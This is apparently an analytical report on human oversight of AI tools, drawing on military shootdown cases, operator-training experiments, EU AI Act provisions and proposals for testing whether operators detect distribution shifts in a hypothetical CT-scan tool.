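On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off. The crew mistook the airliner for a fighter, radioed it several times and got no answer. The captain, Will Rogers, ordered two missiles fired, killing all 290 people on board. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the official investigation found that the plane was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor, while the crew believed it was descending at the speed of a fighter.

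Aegis measured the airliner's climb, but its track numbering made a fatal misunderstanding more likely. Kahn and colleagues conclude that Aegis worked correctly and the crew misread it, which understates Aegis's role. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that Rogers asked about the airliner by its original track number, 4474, after Aegis had switched it to a number from another ship and given 4474 to a US Navy jet. He was told that track 4474 was descending, which was true of the jet but not the airliner. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School study, examines how far this mix-up could explain the shootdown.

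The crew's preparation did not suit the situation either. In the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*, a former Aegis captain said that the Navy's focus on a war with the Soviet Union had not prepared sailors for a gulf where attackers mixed with commercial traffic. Like an AI system after a distribution shift, the Aegis and Patriot crews faced a different mixture of cases from the one they had practised on.

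In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected, and the other narrowly missed the second jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system was not working, and the sailors on watch did not know it. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's group.

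The Navy's practice gives people more of the identification work, but these four cases are too few to show whether it is safer, and the number of times crews correctly held fire is unknown. The cases do show that human identification can also fail under pressure, especially when the crew believes that broken equipment is working.

### What pressure does to judgement

Official investigators of the Vincennes case suspected that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" had played a major role. Once the crew believed that a fighter was attacking, they did not look hard enough for contrary evidence, such as the airliner's rising altitude, which was available to them. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators of the Gettysburg case blamed a false belief that the IFF and the data link to other ships and aircraft were working. The captain had lost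 situational awareness, and his team could not help him regain it.

People in a hurry may also defer to a system they think knows more. The captain of USS Sides, a nearby ship, had judged that Flight 655 was an airliner because it was climbing gradually and gave off no signals typical of a fighter. But he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes better information and did not share his assessment.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, found that people were better able to depart from an AI system's wrong predictions when they had more time. They then gave people more time when the system had low confidence. When this policy was explained to them, people did better in cases where the system was both unsure and wrong. But the policy would give people the least time when a distribution shift had made the system confidently wrong.

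Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Time pressure changed which kinds of AI help were most useful, and people who tended to follow wrong advice used the help differently from others. A hospital therefore can't assume that a display its doctors used well in a quiet trial will work as well in an emergency.

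Relying more on a system when time is short is partly reasonable. As the earlier calculation showed, a doctor whose error rate rises to 25 percent when she hurries should want much stronger evidence before she overrides the tool. Relying on it more becomes harmful when she assumes it is as accurate as usual in conditions where it isn't.

Operators may also fear blame, although the evidence for this is weaker. Crews can learn little from how these cases were punished. Central Command disciplined nobody in the Tornado case. In the Flight 655 case, the Defense Secretary directed that an administrative censure be withdrawn, according to his memo in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). In the 2003 F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement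 after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crew had done what the Army trained them to do and the board was judging with hindsight. The Navy relieved the Gettysburg's captain of command about a month after the ship fired.

These decisions don't show what the operators feared at the time. But an operator who expects people to blame her for an unnecessary stop but the system for a wrong answer has a reason to let the system continue.

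### Making the decision earlier

An organisation can work through some of the reasoning before anyone is under pressure. Suppose one CT software update in 20 causes a mismatch that makes every scan unlike those the tool was trained on. The department could ask a city radiologist to check the tool's first eight answers after each update. A wrong answer is four times as likely with a mismatch as without one (40 percent compared with 10), and a right answer is two-thirds as likely (60 percent compared with 90). If three of the eight answers are wrong, the probability of a mismatch rises from 5 percent to about 31 percent, above the threshold of 20 percent. If only two are wrong, it rises to about 7 percent.

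The department can therefore agree to switch the tool off if it gets at least three of the eight scans wrong. This rule would catch about 68 percent of harmful updates and stop about 4 percent of harmless ones. The doctor on duty does not need to calculate anything, but someone has to check the eight scans promptly, and doctors should read them by hand in the meantime.

A stop also needs a safe default for what happens until someone makes a new decision. With the CT tool stopped, the doctor could read scans manually and call the city about any difficult ones. The standby order for Patriot's launchers was a sensible default, but it failed because the order to prepare also allowed the system to fire. A hospital could make the same kind of mistake if a technician restarted the tool to test it and the software immediately began sending results to doctors. Testing the tool and returning it to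 clinical use should be separate commands.

Some defaults protect people from one danger but expose them to another. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from an Air Force controller. Luckily, no more missiles came, but Hawley says the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, because there is often too little time to get approval to fire at a ballistic missile.

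Where no default is safe, preventing the hard decision helps more. The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the British inquiry, recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted safe return corridors for aircraft. These measures would reduce how often a crew has one minute to decide whether to fire on a friendly jet.

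People also need authority to halt the system without a penalty. Four out of five scans that just meet the doctor's 20 percent threshold will turn out to be familiar. If her hospital treats each of those stops as a mistake, it will teach her to wait for more certainty than she should. The hospital should instead judge a stop by what she knew at the time, and keep any report short enough that the paperwork does not deter her from stopping.

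The authority to stop or override has to extend beyond the person in charge. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of "forceful backup" on the Gettysburg among the causes, meaning that others did not step in strongly enough to correct a mistake. After the first report that the ship was shooting at friendly aircraft, the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. A rule agreed beforehand could specify who must order a pause after such a report, though even a short pause is risky during a real attack.

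### The limits of fixed rules

A rule covers only the situations its writers foresaw. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed their rules of engagement. A procedure existed for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the Tornado's crew could use it only if they knew about the failure. Hawley reports that the Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when unscripted events put crews in situations they had not practised.

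Rules based on symptoms are less vulnerable to this than rules based on causes. The limit of three wrong answers in eight works whether the errors come from the scanner, the patients or something nobody has considered. But it takes effect only after errors have happened and someone has recognised them, and it may miss a fault that affects only one kind of patient.

A department can also treat its rules as a minimum. The doctor must stop when a rule requires it, and may stop for any other reason that worries her. This lets her respond to situations the rules don't cover, but she again has to rely on her own judgement under pressure. She will have more time to judge these situations if the rules already cover the children, the metal implants and the recent software update.

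## Choosing, training and testing operators

A hospital can write rules for children, metal implants and software updates, but it depends on the doctor's judgement for everything else. It therefore has to decide who may supervise the CT tool, how to train them, and how to test whether they can do the job. European law and US military policy both set requirements for operators, but neither requires anyone to measure how often an operator notices a mismatch.

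### What the rules require

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which covers AI systems of every kind, originally required organisations that supply or use AI to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, weakened this duty in July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The legislators reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones. The rural hospital could probably comply by giving its doctors a suitable course, regardless of how much they learned from it.

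Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems and mainly binds the company that makes them. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company must supply the system in a form that lets operators understand its limits and monitor it, "including in view of detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Operators must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, override an output, and stop the system in a safe state. The phrase about anomalies is the closest the Act comes to requiring operators to detect a distribution shift.

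Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. The Act does not define how much competence is necessary.

The Omnibus did not change the text of either article. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the amendments in order, and the list skips from Article 11 to Article 17 and from Article 25 to Article 27. But it did postpone both articles, along with the other duties for high-risk systems, so they will apply to most diagnostic tools from 2 August 2028.

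Even then, they may not apply to the CT tool. If the company starts selling it before that date, the duties begin only when its design changes significantly, and hospitals can keep buying new copies of the same model until then. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) The European Commission must also specify, by August 2027, where existing product law protects people well enough to limit some of the Act's requirements. For medical devices, it may limit Article 14 but not Article 26.

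The US Defense Department last updated its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and training that helps operators understand what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), people who authorise or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

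The directive's wording may change soon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone or missile that strikes them. This broader definition would matter to operators of target-recognition programs like the one General Simpson described, because the directive's requirements are written for weapon systems.

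All these rules require things an inspector can find in a file, such as a course, a test report or the name of the person in charge. Bauer argues that Article 14 sets a standard of capability, which a regulator cannot observe, and that assigning and training someone are poor evidence of that capability. He runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but his point fits the experiments, in which training often failed to improve people's decisions. Companies asked to show that they have assigned competent operators often offer even weaker evidence, such as an organisational chart, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*.

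### Teaching with chosen examples

General lessons about AI have had mixed results, so some researchers have instead taught people where one particular system is better or worse than they are. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, assumed that people judge a new case by remembering similar ones, and fall back on their old habits when they remember nothing similar enough. Their software adds examples to a lesson one at a time until it is full, each time choosing the example that it estimates would help the person and the AI avoid the most errors together.

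If people do learn in this way, and each example represents a group of cases in which the same choice is always right, the lesson provably achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the improvement from the best possible lesson of the same length.

The researchers tested the method on 150 online workers, who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. A simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. One group of 50 first worked through nine chosen examples. After answering each one, they learned whether they and the AI had been right, and saw two contrasting examples and some typical words for the topic. They then wrote a rule for themselves, such as "the AI is bad at chemistry and flowers". During the test, they could answer a question themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer. A second group was not trained but could see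 the AI's answers during the test.

The two groups did about equally well, with average scores of 58.2 and 57.6 out of 100 for how closely their answers matched the correct ones. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the taught group, since the untaught group had more information. Within the taught group, the 25 people who wrote accurate rules scored 62.8, while the other 25 scored 53.5. The lesson may not explain the whole difference, because people who wrote accurate rules may simply have been better at the task. Mozannar and colleagues also found that people with accurate rules often failed to follow them, so a hospital would have to test both whether operators know where a system fails and whether they act on that knowledge.

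### Learning when to ignore the system

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues later tested a similar method with real models in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). They first recorded how well people performed alone and how often those people used the AI's answer. Software then looked for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model described each group in words for use in a rule, such as ignoring the AI on "highway during the night". During training, people tried a case from each group and found out whether they and the AI were right. They then saw the rule, more cases from the group, and how accurate people and the AI were on that group. At the end, they repeated the cases they had got wrong.

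In one task, people had to say whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. The table shows the results for this task and for multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, where the AI was GPT-3.5.

| | Traffic lights | Academic questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no training | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after training | 82.6% | 74.4% |
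| People with AI and a rule on screen, no training | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Training raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, a statistically significant gain, and people spent less time on each picture. Training made no difference on the academic questions. Showing the relevant rule beside each case, without any training, had no significant benefit in either task and may have made performance worse on the academic questions.

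Mozannar and colleagues suggest that training failed on the academic questions because the AI was so much better than the people and gave convincing explanations. This seems plausible, since someone who is right only half the time gains little from knowing when to ignore an AI that is usually right. On traffic lights, people and the AI were about equally accurate overall, so people had more to gain from learning which pictures to trust the AI on and which to judge themselves. The rural doctor would benefit most from such rules on the kinds of scan she reads about as well as the tool does.

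The hospital would have to derive the rules from its own scans. In the study, the pictures used to find the rules and those used in the test came from the same collection, so the result does not show that rules still hold after a distribution shift. The local test in the earlier example produced 44 errors, which may be enough to reveal one or two broad patterns, such as missed bleeds near the base of the skull, but not enough to derive ten separate rules. A new scanner could also make any of the rules wrong.

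### Practising with failures

Operators can learn from rules and examples where a system fails, and experiencing failures may also persuade them to check its output. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people supervise a simulated process-control system. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs, and participants could check a diagnosis against the system's readings before acting on it. During training, some participants occasionally received wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that the aid might make mistakes.

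People who had experienced failures checked more of the relevant readings afterwards, though still not all of them. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, those who followed it tended to be the ones who had checked least. This suggests that a warning in a training course is a poor substitute for catching the system making an error, but the experiment was small, and more checking does not necessarily lead to more correct decisions.

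The hotel-review experiment by He, Bharos and Gadiraju seems to contradict this, because people became more sceptical without getting better at telling good advice from bad. One difference is that the advice was wrong in half of the hotel-review practice cases, whereas failures in the process-control training were rare. Checking was also more useful in the simulator, where the readings showed whether a diagnosis was right, than in the hotel-review task, where people had nothing comparable to look up. Training with failures is therefore likely to help the rural doctor most if she also learns what to check, such as the slice thickness or an earlier scan of the same patient.

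### Who is qualified, and for how long

Completing a course or holding a job title does not show that someone can supervise a particular system. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers software that helps commanders understand a situation and choose what to do. It proposes training and qualification for operators, and repeated certification instead of a single approval. Kahn and colleagues, also at CSET, had earlier recommended qualification standards for users' understanding of AI systems. These proposals are based on cases and expert judgement, and nobody has yet shown that qualified operators detect more mismatches than others.

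Qualifications that expire suit AI systems well, because an operator's knowledge can become outdated even if she forgets nothing. For the CT tool, a certificate could name the software version and the scanner on which the doctor qualified, and lapse after a year, or earlier if either changed.

Fully retraining the doctor after every update would take too much time in a small department. The hospital could instead show her the stored test scans on which the old and new versions disagree. If the new version misses five bleeds that the old one found, she can study those five in a few minutes.

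Qualification can also help with choosing operators. In the experiments described earlier, people with more skill in mathematics or in the task resisted wrong advice somewhat better, but the differences were too small and uncertain to justify choosing operators by exam results. A hospital learns more by testing candidates on the job they will do. If only two of its six doctors pass, it may have to change the night rota or send more scans to the city. Such disruption is presumably why some organisations would prefer not to test.

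### Testing with planted mismatches

The most direct test is to mix scans that the tool should not handle into a doctor's work and count how many she notices. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

Suppose the hospital wants to be 95 percent confident that a doctor detects at least 90 percent of mismatches. If her true rate were 90 percent and the cases were independent, she would detect all n planted scans with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2 percent for 28 scans and 4.7 percent for 29. If she detects 29 out of 29, the hospital can therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence that her detection rate is at least 90 percent.

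The hospital can allow a few misses if it plants more scans, which is fairer to good doctors:

| Misses allowed | Planted scans needed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 95% | Chance of passing with a true rate of 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 56% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 77% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 88% |

More than three-quarters of doctors who detect 95 percent of mismatches would fail the shortest test. If the hospital let doctors retake it until they passed, the test would lose its meaning, because a doctor who detects only 90 percent has about a 13 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A lower standard is much easier to test, since 14 detections out of 14 are enough to show a rate of at least 80 percent.

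A doctor who flagged every scan would pass all of these tests, so the hospital must also count her false alarms. If she flags 5 of 100 ordinary scans, her false-alarm rate is probably between 2 and 11 percent. The hospital should also check what she does next, because remarking that a scan looks odd does not protect the patient if she then accepts the tool's answer.

The planted scans should be as rare as possible. A doctor will probably miss more problems when they are rare, as the radiologists in the mammogram study did, so one who passes in a one-hour session may do worse at night. But if the rural department plants one scan among every 50 real ones, it will take about six months to show a doctor 29 of them, and longer if several doctors share the work. The reading centre, where a radiologist sees 480 scans a shift, could plant one in every hundred and have a result after about six shifts.

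Planted cases can also differ from real mismatches in other ways. People have to think of them, so they tend to be kinds of mismatch that are already known. A planted scan may also look out of place for reasons unrelated to the tool, such as the patient having no earlier records. Doctors who talk to each other will soon recognise scans that are reused. And 29 scans with metal implants are more like one test repeated 29 times than 29 different tests. They show that the doctor recognises metal, but not whether she would notice a change in the scanner's software.

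The statistical guarantee covers only mismatches like those the hospital sampled. The hospital can widen the sample with scans from its own log of surprising errors, from other hospitals with the same tool, and from a scanner the doctor has not seen before. It should also reserve some kinds of mismatch for the test, since a doctor who recognises a kind she has not practised on is more likely to cope with the next unexpected one. The test should exclude prevalence shifts, because a doctor cannot detect them from a single scan.

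Before a doctor acts on a planted scan, the software has to reveal that it was planted, so that no one orders treatment for a patient who does not exist. But if she finds out too early, the hospital won't see whether she would have overridden the tool.

### Losing the skill to work without the system

An operator who passes a test may lose her ability later, partly because she uses the system. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They looked only at examinations performed without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after. The 95 percent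 confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

All 19 doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 examinations. If the AI caused the fall, three months of part-time use were enough to affect them.

But the study cannot show that using AI weakened the doctors' skill, because it compared two periods and had no group of doctors who worked without AI throughout. The total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients in the second period may also have had fewer adenomas, although the study adjusted for some differences between the patients in the two periods. Nobody examined the patients a second time to find out what the doctors had missed. Even if the doctors did miss more, they may have kept their skill and looked less carefully when the AI was off. The result is a good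 reason to monitor doctors' skill, but it is weak evidence of how fast that skill declines.

A loss of skill would affect the doctor's decisions to override the tool as well as her own readings. If her error rate in the earlier calculation rose from 16 to 20 percent, her threshold for switching to manual reading would rise from 20 to 33 percent. She would be right to defer to the tool more often, even though it had not improved. After enough loss of skill, she would rarely have good reason to override the tool, and her oversight would add little.

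A hospital can check whether its doctors' own skill is changing by having them read some scans without the AI tool and comparing the results over the years. These readings also give the doctors practice. An operator's qualification should include a test without the system, because when conditions differ from those the system was trained for, her usefulness depends on how well she can work without it.

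### The case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that requiring people to oversee these algorithms is a mistaken approach. He examined 41 such policies, which apply in settings such as courts and welfare offices. Some forbid decisions made entirely by a machine. Others require that officials can override the algorithm or that their involvement is meaningful.

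Green's first objection is that, according to the evidence, people cannot do what these policies ask. They defer to wrong advice, override good advice and struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is. His second objection is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives false reassurance and helps governments justify using flawed algorithms. Such a policy also shifts the blame for errors from the people who built or bought the system to the official who failed to catch them.

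*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related criticism that Article 14 ignores how much harder a system becomes to supervise as it gets more accurate. That is not quite fair, because Article 14 names automation bias, but it requires only that operators be enabled to "remain aware" of it. Awareness was not enough for clinicians in Wang and colleagues' study, who followed some wrong answers despite a warning.

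Green's second objection is hard to dismiss. The rural hospital could buy the CT tool, skip the local test, and say the doctor on duty is its safeguard. If she missed a bleed that the tool had also missed, she would probably have to explain the mistake before the person who signed the contract did.

His first objection goes a little too far if it means that people can never supervise AI well. Training improved decisions about traffic lights, and the clinicians in Wang's study made far fewer errors with AI than without it. Many of the discouraging experiments used online volunteers who had no experience of the task and nothing at stake. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that nobody should assume an operator can catch a system's errors until that ability has been tested. This is still a serious criticism of policies that require oversight but no test.

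### What could replace the assumption

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. For the CT tool, the hospital would have to show that its doctors detect planted mismatches before any patient depends on them to do so.

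This would prevent the worst cases, but a small hospital can't run a large trial, and waiting for one harms patients if the tool would have helped them. So the requirement should be to compare the tool and its operator with the care patients get now. Hospitals that use the same tool could share the work, as long as each one checks whatever differs locally, such as the scanner. The evidence would also go out of date, so approval should last only until the conditions change.

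Another reply to Green is to divide oversight so that no one person has to catch everything. In Gaube and colleagues' layers of oversight, the doctor checks individual scans and someone else looks for patterns across many scans. The AI Act requires a limited form of this for one use, identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. According to European Commission guidance on Article 14, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

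A second person helps less when both people tend to miss the same mismatches. If two doctors each detect 80 percent of mismatches and their errors are independent, at least one of them will detect 96 percent. But if 15 percent of mismatches leave no visible trace in the image, neither doctor can detect those, and together they will find only about 85 percent. To find the rest, the hospital needs a different kind of evidence, such as the final diagnoses or the scanner's update log. When two people share the work, each may also assume the other has checked.

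In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Cummings (2019), a former US Navy fighter pilot who studies how people work with automation, argues that the debate over meaningful human control should shift to "meaningful human certification". People make many mistakes when they have to identify targets under time pressure, so keeping a person in control at that moment may not protect anyone. She thinks governments should demand rigorous tests showing that a weapon does at least as well as people would in the same conditions. People would then exercise their judgement mainly when they design, test and approve the weapon, with time to think.

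The argument is persuasive for decisions that leave a person only seconds, and it also applies to the CT tool. If the tool reads a certain kind of scan better than the doctor does, her hurried second look may add little. Existing US weapons policy combines the two approaches. It requires testing and requires that people be able to intervene if a weapon begins to operate in unintended ways, according to AGORA's summary of the directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*.

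Certification also depends on the match between the test and the conditions of use. A tool certified on scans from three city hospitals could fail in a rural hospital just as easily as an uncertified one. A certificate therefore has to state the conditions it covers, and someone has to notice when they no longer hold. This is often easier than judging a single scan, because new scanners and software updates leave records. The hospital can assign the task to a technician, who would suspend the certificate until the tool passes another local test. The doctor would still have to deal with the occasional patient outside the certified conditions, but she would no longer be the only person looking for a mismatch.
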